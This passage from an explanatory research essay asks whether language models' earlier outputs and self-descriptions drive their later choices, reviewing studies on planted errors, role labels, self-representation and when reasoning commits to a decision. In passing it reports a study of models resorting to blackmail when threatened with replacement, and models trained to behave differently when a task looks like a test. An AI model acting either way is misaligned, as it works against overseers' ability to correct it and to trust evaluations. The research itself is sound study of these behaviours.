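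A follow-up shows that an error carried forward can easily be mistaken for new errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, process a ledger one record at a time and include in each reply a counter that rose by one. In ordinary runs, the model never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one past reply so that its counter was 10 too high, the model went on counting from the false number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true value came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count, usually within one step.

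The model may have continued from the wrong number because it was instructed to continue the count, and adding one to the last number is a sensible way to do that. Under the scoring rule from the addition task, every step after the planted error would count as correct. So the result shows that the model relied on its earlier output, but not that seeing an error made it more careless.

Serval also found that a model can stick to its own earlier answers even after a correction. Irrelevant text before each message made the counter go wrong without any planted error, and a reminder before every message prevented this. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. In 5 of the 15 runs where the counter had gone wrong, the model continued from its own false number and never returned to the true one.

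### Copying, inference or imitation?

At least three mechanisms could be at work in these experiments, and they predict different things about self-descriptions.

*Copying* means that text in the context becomes more likely to appear again, regardless of its content. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found clear signs of copying in *Pigeonholing*. They gave seven small open models difficult science questions with four options and planted a randomly chosen wrong option as the assistant's earlier answer. If the planted answer had no influence, it would match about a third of the models' wrong answers. After the same exchange had appeared ten times, it matched between 75% and 99% of them.

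Copying also happens when the earlier answer was not an error. Nam and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro open-ended questions 50 times each, and on one set it gave an average of 49 different replies per question. When the conversation already contained five copies of one of its replies, the average fell to 8. GPT-4.1's average fell only from 48 to 46, so the tendency varies greatly between models.

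Copying can't explain everything, though. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as they took over a planning task in which another model had already entered a wrong value. When a note from the user gave the correct value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note. The researchers also edited the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value itself, but left the wrong value in the plan. The share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%. If the models were simply copying values they could see, the edited record should have helped.

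A likely reason is that the model took the edited record to mean that the entry needed no more work. This would be *inference*, in which a model treats what it has said or done as evidence about how things stand. The two edits differed in several ways, including whether the wrong value was still visible, so Pakhomov and colleagues do not rule out other explanations. Inference also fits much of what Kumaran and colleagues found. Gemma usually rejected a planted answer that it could easily check, and it gave no weight to an answer from a source of unknown accuracy. Treating one's earlier answer as probably right is often sensible, but in the latitude task it meant counting the same knowledge twice.

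*Imitation* means the model treats its history as a sample of the author's work and continues at the same standard. This explanation fits self-conditioning best. Each turn of the addition task has a different correct total, so copying an old one wouldn't produce the observed errors, and trusting an old total is no reason to add the next number wrongly. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model may drift toward a personality that makes errors.

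They also mention a less personal explanation. A model that reads 99 totals that don't match the words may learn that the task isn't addition, much as it would learn an unfamiliar task from examples. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by planting wrong totals and then asking for countries' capitals. A model imitating a careless author would get more capitals wrong too, but a changed rule for addition shouldn't affect those answers.

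### From answers to self-descriptions

Suppose a model has written "I'm bold" and now faces a gamble.

| Mechanism | Effect of an earlier wrong answer | What it predicts after "I'm bold" |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The same wrong answer again | More claims to be bold, but no more gambling |
| Inference | More confidence in the wrong answer, especially if it is hard to check | More gambling, if the model consults its supposed boldness when it decides |
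| Imitation | New errors on new questions | More gambling, and perhaps other risks that the sentence doesn't mention |

A model can sometimes discover that its factual answer is wrong. For example, it can test whether 13 divides 9677, and the result can override an earlier "No". It has no comparable way to test "I'm bold", although its trained disposition may still push it toward caution. If models rely on their earlier answers most when they can't check them, self-descriptions could influence later behavior more than factual answers do, but none of these experiments tests that.

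The nearest evidence comes from a study of opinions, in which Nam and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor employees with tracking tools. Without any planted text, the models departed from their usual answer less than 5% of the time. This rose to 28% when an earlier assistant turn took the opposite side, and to 18% when the user did. So a false record of their own opinion swayed the models more than a user's opinion did, but they still gave their usual answer in most cases.

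Like the experiments on preferences by Wang and colleagues, this measures whether a model repeats a planted position. A model could do that by copying, with no change to the rest of its behavior. Snowballing involves slightly more than copying, because the model produces a false factorization that wasn't in its initial answer, "No."

Self-conditioning is closer to the gamble case, since the planted text changes performance on questions it doesn't answer. But the planted text is a record of behavior rather than a self-description, and a hundred wrong totals are much better evidence of carelessness than the sentence "I'm careless with numbers". An experimenter could compare the two effects by pairing each of two histories, one accurate and one full of errors, with each of two self-descriptions, "I'm careful with numbers" and "I'm careless with numbers". Suppose accuracy at turn 100 fell from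 95% to 60% when the history changed, but only to 94% when the self-description changed. The model's statements about itself would then have almost no effect compared with its apparent past behavior.

Reasoning may also protect a model less from its earlier statements about itself than from its earlier arithmetic answers. A reasoning model can work out a new sum without relying on its old totals. It can also weigh the odds of a gamble afresh, but how much risk to accept depends partly on its disposition, which an earlier statement such as "I'm bold" describes.

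Training can change how strongly a model depends on its earlier answers. Nam and colleagues trained three small models on conversations that contained planted mistakes and rewarded correct final answers. When the assistant's turns contained planted errors, these models were 43% more accurate than models given the same kind of training without the mistakes. The training didn't always help them correct their own wrong answers in a live conversation. It used questions with known answers, so the results don't show whether a model can learn to disregard a false statement about its own character.

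## Does it matter that the words are marked as the model's own?

If a user's paragraph about daredevils made a model gamble as often as its own "I'm bold" did, the feedback effect would be ordinary *priming*, in which earlier text makes related behavior more likely, whoever it is attributed to. If the same words had a larger effect in the model's own turn than in a user's, priming couldn't fully explain the effect, and some results already suggest that it doesn't. A false record of a model's own opinion swayed it more than a user's opinion did, and Gemma stopped favoring a visible answer once the prompt credited it to another model.

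A transcript can connect words to the model in several ways. The chat template can label them as the assistant's, a user can refer to them as "your answer", or the wording can resemble the model's own. Researchers have varied each of these separately.

### Same words, different label

An experimenter can test whether the label matters by putting the same passage in the assistant's turn in one transcript and in the user's message in another, then asking the same question after both. If the passage affects the model only through priming, the model should respond the same way in both cases.

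Moving the passage can change more than the label. A model may continue text in its own turn, but it has to reply to text in the user's message. The meaning can change too. "5 × 16 = 96" is wrong in either turn, but "I'm reckless with money" describes the model in one and the user in the other. "The assistant is reckless with money" keeps its meaning, though in the user's message it might be read as an instruction. Researchers have mostly run this test on errors and neutral descriptions, which avoids the problem but makes the results only indirect evidence about self-descriptions.

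### Errors that models leave standing

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran the test on 14 open models that don't reason before answering. In the simplest case, the user asks what 1 + 1 equals, and the sentence "The answer is 3" appears either at the start of the model's reply or at the end of the user's message. In Tsui's example, the model ends its turn without comment when the sentence is in its own reply, but explains that the answer is 2 when the sentence is in the user's message. The full test has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school math problems with an error planted in the solution, and 448 solutions with errors that a language model made itself.

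Tsui defines a model's *blind spot* as

1 − P(right answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right answer | error in the user's message).

The average blind spot was 64.5%. This shortfall is relative to how often the model recovers from the user's errors, so the gap in percentage points varies. With a blind spot of 64.5%, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors recovers from about 28% of those in its own turn, a gap of 52 points. If it recovers from only 20% of the user's errors, the gap is 13 points. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, also had blind spots, of 52.5% and 41.4% respectively.

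The models clearly had the knowledge to correct many of these errors, but their failure to do so doesn't mean they treated the errors as correct because the words were their own. After "The answer is 3", the most likely next token may be the marker that ends the turn, whereas a model always has to reply to a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the ordinary dialogue datasets Tsui examined, the median example contains no words that might signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

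Tsui also found a pattern of activations in two small models that differs between the two versions of the test. Changing this pattern could make the models correct more errors in their own turn. But the label and the position of the error always changed together, so Tsui limits the claim to conversational role and doesn't extend it to authorship. Planted errors may also exaggerate the effect. When Tsui took errors that models had made by themselves and failed to correct, and moved them to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

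Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed one of these differences by ending every version with the same request to check the reasoning so far. They planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning and kept 30 problems where the model had left it uncorrected. Then they added a copy of the step in a user message, a tool's output, or a block of system text tagged as memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective of these labels raised the share of replies that explicitly rejected the error by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two combinations, the models already rejected at least two-thirds of the errors without a copy.

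A copy also draws attention to the error, so Chen and colleagues tested several ways of presenting it to Qwen2.5-72B in arithmetic problems.

| How the wrong step appeared again | Replies that explicitly rejected it |
|---|---|
| No copy | 17% |
| In plain brackets | 33% |
| In a meaningless tag | 40% |
| In system text tagged as memory | 70% |

So setting the error apart from the surrounding text accounts for about 23 of the 53 points, and the memory label accounts for the other 30. In a separate control, placing a copy within the model's own reasoning added only about 7 points.

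Chen and colleagues found that the labels had no significant effect on the models' final answers. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. The study used only 30 problems per combination, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but the label seems mainly to change what a model says about an error.

In all of those versions, though, the error was still in the model's reasoning. In another test, Chen and colleagues took arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and put a wrong step either in its reasoning or in an external message. The model adopted the wrong step in its final answer in 83% of cases when the step was in its reasoning, and in at most 3.3% when it was external. The test used only one model, and the result depended on the instructions. When the external message was a memory block, adding one sentence that told the model to treat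 it as true raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

### "Your previous answer"

A prompt can also tell the model that an opinion is its own, without putting that opinion in the assistant's turn. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a scale from 1 to 7. They then presented each dilemma again with a different answer, which the prompt described as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. They counted a model as committed to the planted answer if it now gave that answer a higher probability than its original favorite.

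GPT-4o committed to the planted answer in 91% of trials when it was presented as the model's own, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same order, with 80%, 61% and 49%. Five newer models committed to an answer presented as their own in only 12% to 42% of trials, and these rates differed from their rates for another AI's answer by 5 to 27 points. GPT-5.4 had both the lowest rate for its own supposed answer and the smallest difference.

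For GPT-4o, much of the effect depended on the word "your". In a smaller test, "Note that your previous answer was" produced commitment in 81% of trials, compared with 13% without "your", 24% without "Note that" and 11% without either. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough by itself, while GPT-5.4 responded about equally to all four versions. So attributing the words to the model can add a lot to priming in some models and almost nothing in others.

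The source mattered less once a model had accepted the planted answer. When Wang and Koch then argued for the original answer, GPT-4o kept the planted one about 24% of the time, regardless of who had supposedly given it. This comparison includes only trials where the model had accepted the planted answer, so the dilemmas may differ between sources.

### A mark inside the network

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for a representation of the assistant's text in 25 open models. They placed the same neutral description of about 50 to 65 tokens in an assistant, user or system message and compared the activations. If D_AU is the distance between the activations for the assistant and user versions, and D_AS and D_US are the other two distances, then

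R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS) / 2].

A low value means the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version stands apart. Li and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the other two roles. They say a model has a *self-index* if, at some layer past the first third of the network, the assistant's ratio is the lowest of the three for at least 80% of the test texts. Thirteen of the 25 models had one.

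The researchers then asked the models who had written the message. The researchers had written all the texts themselves, so "you" was never literally true, and the question tested only whether a model's answer followed the label. Seven models answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for the others. All seven also had a self-index, which would happen with a probability of 0.004 if the two results were unrelated. The other six models with a self-index didn't reach the 10-point threshold.

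To test whether models use this mark, Li and colleagues edited the activations along eight directions per layer, either removing the mark from an assistant message or adding it to a user message. In all six models they edited, removing it cut the rate of "you" to 7% or less. Adding it made the models claim user messages more often, though the effect varied greatly in size. The models could still multiply and report the last number in the message, so the edits hadn't damaged their general abilities.

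The mark also affected which role the models took in a number-guessing game. One player, the "setter", thinks of a number and says "Go ahead", and the other guesses. A message announces that its writer is the setter. If the message is in the assistant's turn, the model should say "Go ahead", and if it is in the user's turn, the model should guess. Some models couldn't play reliably enough to test. In all nine remaining combinations of model setup and prompt, at least one of the two edits shifted the model's role as predicted, and no edit shifted it the other way.

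This is the clearest evidence that marking a statement as the model's own can change its effect, and the message is close to a self-description. "The writer of this message is the setter" primes the same ideas in either turn, but the right response depends on who the writer is. Still, the rules of the game specify what a setter does, and no such rule links "I'm bold" to taking a particular gamble. A model could use the mark to work out whose turn it is but ignore it when weighing a risk.

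The mark can also depend on formatting. The chat template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues removed the block, the probability that the model claimed its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10 if it answered without reasoning first. When it reasoned first, it still claimed 63% of them.

The twelve models without a self-index may still respond differently to different roles, because the test measures only whether text in the assistant's turn stands out more than text in the user's turn or the system message. But moving a text from the user's turn to the assistant's typically changed their next-token predictions less than moving it to the system message. The self-index had no clear relation to scores on a science benchmark. Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B lacked a self-index, so training must play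 a part.

### The model's own wording

Li and colleagues kept the words the same and changed the label. G. and Lindsey varied both the label and who had written the words. They found that models are most certain when reading their own replies. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this held whether the replies appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or in plain text with no template. The assistant's turn lowered Llama's uncertainty further, so familiar wording and the label each had an effect.

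The effect of familiar wording increased with model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters were no more certain when reading their own text than when reading other models' text. At about 70 billion, the difference in entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats. (For comparison, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats.)

G. and Lindsey could follow the effect through training in one open model, OLMo-3 32B, because its developers released versions from several stages. The base model was almost equally certain about its own text and other text. After training on example dialogues, the model was more certain about its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. After training on pairs of better and worse replies, the difference appeared in all three formats, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks widened it. G. and Lindsey were surprised that the first two of these three stages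 can produce the effect without training the model on replies it generates during training.

A model's greater certainty after its own text has been described as recognition, but familiarity may be enough to explain it. A model assigns higher probability to its own phrasing, and its predictions are more certain after high-probability text.

We also can't tell from lower uncertainty which way a self-description will shift a choice. If "I'm bold" in the model's own phrasing only made it more decisive, it might raise a 60% gambling rate to 75% but lower a 40% rate to 25%. The experiments used simple prompts and models well behind the current ones. An agent's context mixes its own text with a lot of tool output and documents, and G. and Lindsey don't know whether the effect persists there.

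### An essay about Putin

A psychology experiment in *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) varied whether the model seemed to have chosen its words. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated subject. The researchers then asked it to rate Putin on four questions, such as how good a leader he is overall, and told it that this was a separate task and to ignore the essay. GPT-4o still rated him much more favorably after a positive essay and much less favorably after a negative one.

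This could easily be priming, since an essay full of praise makes further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues tried to separate priming from self-consistency with a method from research on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people are thought to feel when they act against their own views. In theory, people ordered to write such an essay can attribute it to the order, but people who believe they chose to write it have to reconcile it with their views, and may change those views to fit. Priming shouldn't depend on choice, because the same praise is in the context either way. A larger shift when the model is given a choice would therefore suggest that its ratings depend on the essay being its own act.

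In the main experiment, with 900 conversations, researchers either ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose freely. The choice was mostly nominal, because they added that they already had plenty of one kind and the other would be more useful. The scores below are in standard deviations.

| Essay | Rating of Putin after an order | Rating of Putin after a "free choice" |
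|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the unrelated essay, the positive essay raised ratings by 0.95 when the model was ordered to write it and by 1.24 when it was given a choice. The negative essay lowered them by 0.81 and 1.09. The shift under orders was therefore about three-quarters of the shift with a choice, so only the remaining quarter could be evidence of self-consistency.

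Lehr and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it could choose. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated all 600 essays about Putin for quality and how positive they were, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human sense of self, though they think it most likely mimics people and don't suggest it is conscious.

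### The critics and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reject this conclusion in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argue that any effect in a language model works through its context, so the choice result cannot rule out context as an explanation. Small changes in a prompt's wording or format can greatly alter a model's output, and "you can choose freely" is one such change.

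They also repeated the first experiment in the chat interface, in the developer interface, and with the whole exchange in a single message. In each version, the essay was written either by the model or by the user. Ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay in every case, so the basic effect doesn't require the model to have written it.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they treated the model as human, since they had claimed only mimicry. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

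The critics' experiments support priming as the explanation for most of the shift, but they don't settle what causes the rest. Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between choice and order. Finding an effect both when the user wrote the essay and when the model did doesn't show that the effects are equal. For example, a user's essay could shift ratings by 0.9 standard deviations and the model's own by 1.2.

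Choice may also be a poor test of self-consistency, because its effect is uncertain even in people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students who wrote an essay supporting a tuition increase shifted their attitudes, but those given a choice about writing it were no more likely to shift than those given none. GPT-4o matched the textbook account of dissonance better than these students did, and it may have learned the pattern from descriptions of the classic experiments.

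Something similar seems to have happened with another famous experiment, in which people go along with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B ignored the group unless the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model would give the correct length and then follow the group anyway. Two Llama models ignored the group whether or not the experiment was named. Lehr and colleagues used a standard instruction from dissonance research, so GPT-4o could have recognized the instruction and produced the usual result, although nobody has shown that it did.

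An experiment that combined the two approaches could separate these explanations. GPT-4o would either be told to write the essay or be offered a choice. Just before the ratings, the prompt would credit the essay either to GPT-4o or to another AI. If offering a choice added the same 0.3 standard deviations whichever AI was credited, the wording of the offer would probably be responsible. If it added 0.3 only when GPT-4o was credited, the effect would depend on the model treating the essay as its own. This experiment would measure only what GPT-4o says about Putin, so finding an effect on what it does would take a further test.

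## Does the statement make the decision or record one already made?

A self-description can change what a model does next without making the decision, if the model would almost always have written that description. Prefill experiments can't detect this because they measure what happens when someone replaces the description, not how likely the model was to write it.

### Passing on a choice or settling it

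Imagine two models that respond to their own words in exactly the same way and differ only in how often they write each sentence.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it writes "I'm cautious" | 99% | 50% |
| Runs in which it writes "I'm bold" | 1% | 50% |
| Gambles after "I'm cautious" | 5% | 5% |
| Gambles after "I'm bold" | 95% | 95% |
| Gambles over all runs | 5.9% | 50% |
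| Fall in that rate when it writes "I'm cautious" | 0.9 points | 45 points |

An experimenter who swaps one sentence for the other will find an effect of 90 points in both models. But anyone who knew the first model's habits could have predicted beforehand that it would turn the gamble down. The prompt and the weights had nearly fixed that choice, and the sentence transmitted it. In the second model, the choice was open until the sampler picked a sentence, which then largely determined it.

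More generally, suppose a model writes a sentence with probability p and its opposite the rest of the time, and swapping the two changes the rate of some behavior by Δ. Writing the first sentence then moves the rate by

(1 − p) × Δ

from where it stood before. As p approaches 1, this shrinks to nothing, however large Δ is. The rare sentence is a different matter. When the first model does write "I'm bold", its chance of gambling jumps by 89 points. But that happens in only 10 runs out of 1,000, and adds about 9 gambles.

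A statement can also have little effect on what the model does because Δ is small. The model would then act in much the same way whatever it wrote, and the statement only records a choice that affected its behavior in some other way.

Many self-descriptions probably have a p close to 1. Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models mostly describe AI assistants in general suggests this, though a generic description can still vary from run to run. Wang and colleagues ensured that p was close to 1 in their preference experiments by keeping only questions with stable answers. Inserted text often reversed those answers, so Δ was large, but the model's own statement would have decided almost nothing.

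### Commitment before the wording

A model can favor an answer well before it states one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, timed this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They asked it, for example, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and told it to write five lines with the verdict in the last. At every token before the verdict, they computed how likely the model was to continue with each answer:

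δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P(yes) is the total probability of a fixed list of ways to word "yes", and P(no) is the same for "no". At δ = 2, "yes" gets about 88% of the probability that the two answers share. The model counts as committed at the first token where δ favors its eventual answer by at least 2 and never changes sides again before the answer appears.

The model committed to its answer an average of 17 tokens before the answer became readable. The lead was 20 tokens with a reworded prompt and 31 when the question was which of two sums was larger. For eight of the wrong answers in that last task, the model had still committed to the wrong answer about 19 tokens ahead. So δ tracks the answer the model is going to give, whether or not it is correct.

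The verdict, then, mostly records a preference the model already had, though the model may have formed it only after it started writing. In the basic task, the model committed roughly 26 tokens into the reply, so the text it had already written may have produced the preference. In the comparison task, it committed after only about 5 tokens, which leaves much less text that could have influenced it.

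Zhang and colleagues always took the most likely token, so chance played no part in these runs. They also identified the moment of commitment by looking back from the finished reply. When they altered the model's activations to change δ, the final answer didn't reliably change with it, so δ is more useful for timing the commitment than for controlling the answer.

### Forcing a choice from unfinished reasoning

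Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured when a model chose an action rather than an answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid described in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it reasoned and then chose up, down, left or right.

To find the model's most probable move partway through its reasoning, the researchers cut the reasoning off, added a fixed phrase prompting an answer, and read the probabilities of the four moves. They did this at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions. They counted a decision as committed at the earliest cut from which the most probable move stayed the same. If the most probable moves at seven cuts were up, up, left, up, left, left, left, the commitment would fall at the fifth cut.

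On average, the model's top move changed 6.0 times before it committed to one, and the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The researchers also located the first place in the reasoning where the model named a direction as a possible move, leaving out phrases such as "to the left of the door". In 37.0% of decisions, the model had committed before that point. In the other 63%, it named a possible move before or just as its preference settled, so what it wrote could have helped to settle it.

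A final announcement such as "So I'll go left" almost never makes the decision. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions whose reasoning included a clear statement of the chosen move, the preference had stabilized before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

Replacing such a sentence can still change the move. In 201 cases, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the model's second-favorite move was the right one, then forced a choice. The model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the top move in only 9.6%. This is the first invented model again, with a large Δ and a p close to 1. (The model had to answer right after the added sentence, so we don't know whether it would have gone back to its original choice with more time to reason.)

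### Taking out a single sentence

A forced choice measures the answer a model would give if it had to stop reasoning now, which may differ from the answer it would eventually reach. Resampling gives a better estimate of the eventual answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to hard math problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that restarted just before it. They then compared the final answers, using only the restarts in which the new sentence had a different meaning.

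One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forced answers didn't show this improvement, because the model had chosen a method but hadn't yet carried it out.

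The same thing happened across the 20 solutions. Forced answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more weight to plans and to sentences where the model reconsidered. Once a plan has made a calculation nearly inevitable, the calculation can produce the answer without determining what it is. This also makes the 6.0 switches in the grid harder to interpret, since a forced choice may flip back and forth while the reasoning keeps heading toward the same move.

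Resampling can also mislead, because a model can put a deleted idea back. If an experimenter removes "I should be careful" and the model writes "caution is best here" two sentences later, the deletion will seem to have had no effect. In their study of blackmail, Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until a deleted idea no longer came back, and counted the attempts. Self-preservation sentences disappeared after about one to four attempts, the fewest of any sentence type in all four models.

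In this stricter test, these sentences had almost no effect on the blackmail. With a single round of deletion, all types of sentence had looked about equally important. Inserting self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect, even when the model generated them itself at that point.

Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't treat it as definitive evidence about whether the models act to preserve themselves. The scenario threatens the model with replacement, and deleting the sentence leaves that threat in place. A self-preserving tendency in the weights could respond to the threat whether or not the sentence is there. The result is therefore much better evidence about the statements than about the tendency.

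The same paper includes a case where the choice was open at the start. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a job applicant, and the researchers picked prompts on which its answers varied, with yes given 46% of the time on average. Runs containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had a very small effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the outcome. Remarks that the applicant's previous job was more senior did push the model toward no.

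So whether a statement settles a choice depends on where we start counting. Seen from the prompt, "the answer is no" was close to a coin toss. Seen from the sentence just before it, it was nearly certain. If Pᵢ is the probability of a no after sentence i, and P₀ is the probability before any reasoning, then

Pₙ − P₀ = (P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (Pₙ − Pₙ₋₁),

and the credit goes to the sentences where the probability moved. A concluding statement comes last, when there is usually little left to move.

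### When the choice closes

Several studies from 2026 look for the point in the reasoning at which a model settles on its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made models give an answer after each sentence of their reasoning on math, logic and science problems, using only cases where the reasoning helped. They define the boundary as the sentence that raises the model's confidence most. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Google's Gemma 4 26B, but 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

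They call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", but only in a loose sense, because the model was still using it. Altering half of the numbers in that text changed gpt-oss-20b's answer in 28% of runs, compared with 73% for altering half of the numbers before the boundary. When the later text was left unaltered, it agreed with what had come before.

The kind of question also matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, long before it was apparent from the text. On hard science questions, their accuracy began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on, so the written reasoning seems to have helped the models reach those answers.

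Refusing a harmful request is closer to the dispositions that models describe in themselves. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that a probe could predict fairly well, from the first token of reasoning, whether each of four open models would refuse or comply. The models' reasoning sometimes switched from one stance to the other. To test whether these switches affected the final response, the researchers cut off the reasoning before and after each switch and sampled 100 final responses from each point.

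About 74% of the swings came when the outcome was already locked, meaning that at least 95% of the responses agreed. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect. The rest pushed the response in the direction they stated 87% to 98% of the time. This gives some support to the view that a model's statements matter, but only for a minority of them.

A model may also produce reasons for a choice that someone else has made for it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to use a software tool. A probe could predict the decision before the first reasoning token, with a score above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The researchers then altered the activations to push the model toward or away from using a tool, which reversed between 7% and 79%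 of decisions, depending on the model and test. The reasoning often justified the reversal. In one example, a user asked for a song when the only tool available set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

Not every decision forms this early. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model trained to reason before deciding whether to intervene. For most of the reasoning, a probe of the model's activations predicted the decision little better than the text alone did, but the probe improved sharply near the end. When the same model answered without reasoning, a probe could predict the decision before the model wrote anything. The model may therefore have remained undecided until late in its reasoning.

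In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams ran the most direct test of removing a self-statement. They trained models to use a certain coding style more often when a task looked like a test, then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable remark about being tested. The difference in style between test-like and ordinary tasks was still 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in another. This shows that a habit can operate without the statement that would normally reveal it, but not how often such habits arise by themselves, because the researchers trained this one into the models.

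### What would count as influence for a skeptic

The skeptic has a strong case about statements at the end of reasoning, like "So I'll go left". By then the model has read the question and worked on it, and usually little is left to decide.

A model can say "I'm cautious" several turns before anyone mentions a gamble. The statement can't record a decision about a question the model hasn't read, but it can still pass on an existing disposition. If the model would have called itself cautious in 99 runs out of 100, a skeptic can fairly say that the weights and the prompt made the later choice. The statement can settle that choice only if the model might well have described itself differently, the difference in wording changes what it does, and the choice is otherwise fairly close.

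None of these studies measured both p and Δ for an early self-description and a later choice, although the experiment is simple. A researcher could ask a model 200 times whether it is cautious, leave the replies unedited, and then offer the gamble in each conversation. If it calls itself cautious in 190 runs and bold in 10, and the gambling rates differ by 20 points, then writing "I'm cautious" moves the rate 1 point from the average across all runs, which would trouble few skeptics. With a split of 120 to 80 and the same 20-point difference, the cautious sentence would move the rate by 8 points and the bold one by 12, and skeptics would have to concede that the model's own words had determined some of its choices.

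Δ is what matters to someone who can edit the transcript, since they can insert a sentence the model would almost never write. But a large Δ isn't enough to explain why an unedited model acted as it did. I suspect most stock self-descriptions don't explain this, because post-trained models give them so reliably, but this is a guess about p, which is easy to measure.

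## Does a self-description select one character from many?

A language model can write as a pirate, a nervous clerk or a reckless gambler. If writing "I'm bold" makes a model more likely to gamble later, this may be because the sentence is evidence of a reckless speaker, which makes that character's other habits more likely. This account predicts how far a given self-description should shift behavior. It also predicts that asking a model to describe itself should leave its average behavior unchanged.

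### One network, many speakers

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a language model to a law of physics, which governs an animal's motion without sharing the animal's goals. Similarly, a network that has learned only to predict text can produce characters with any goals, including opposite ones, without having those goals itself. The essay calls the network a *simulator* and its characters *simulacra*. A character can vanish when the scene changes, and one text can contain several.

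Shanahan and colleagues illustrated the idea in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object at the start, but the chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer reduces the set of objects that are still possible. When the person gives up and the chatbot names an object, the person can regenerate that reply. Sometimes the chatbot will name a different object that also fits all the answers, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start.

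According to Shanahan and colleagues, characters work the same way. The model begins with a range of possible speakers, and the conversation narrows it. Saying "I'm bold" rules out some candidates but leaves many, like a "yes" to "Is it alive?" Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they note that a chatbot could easily avoid the problem by writing the object down in hidden text. Many current models can do this in their hidden reasoning. A remark there about their own character could also narrow the range of speakers before the visible reply begins.

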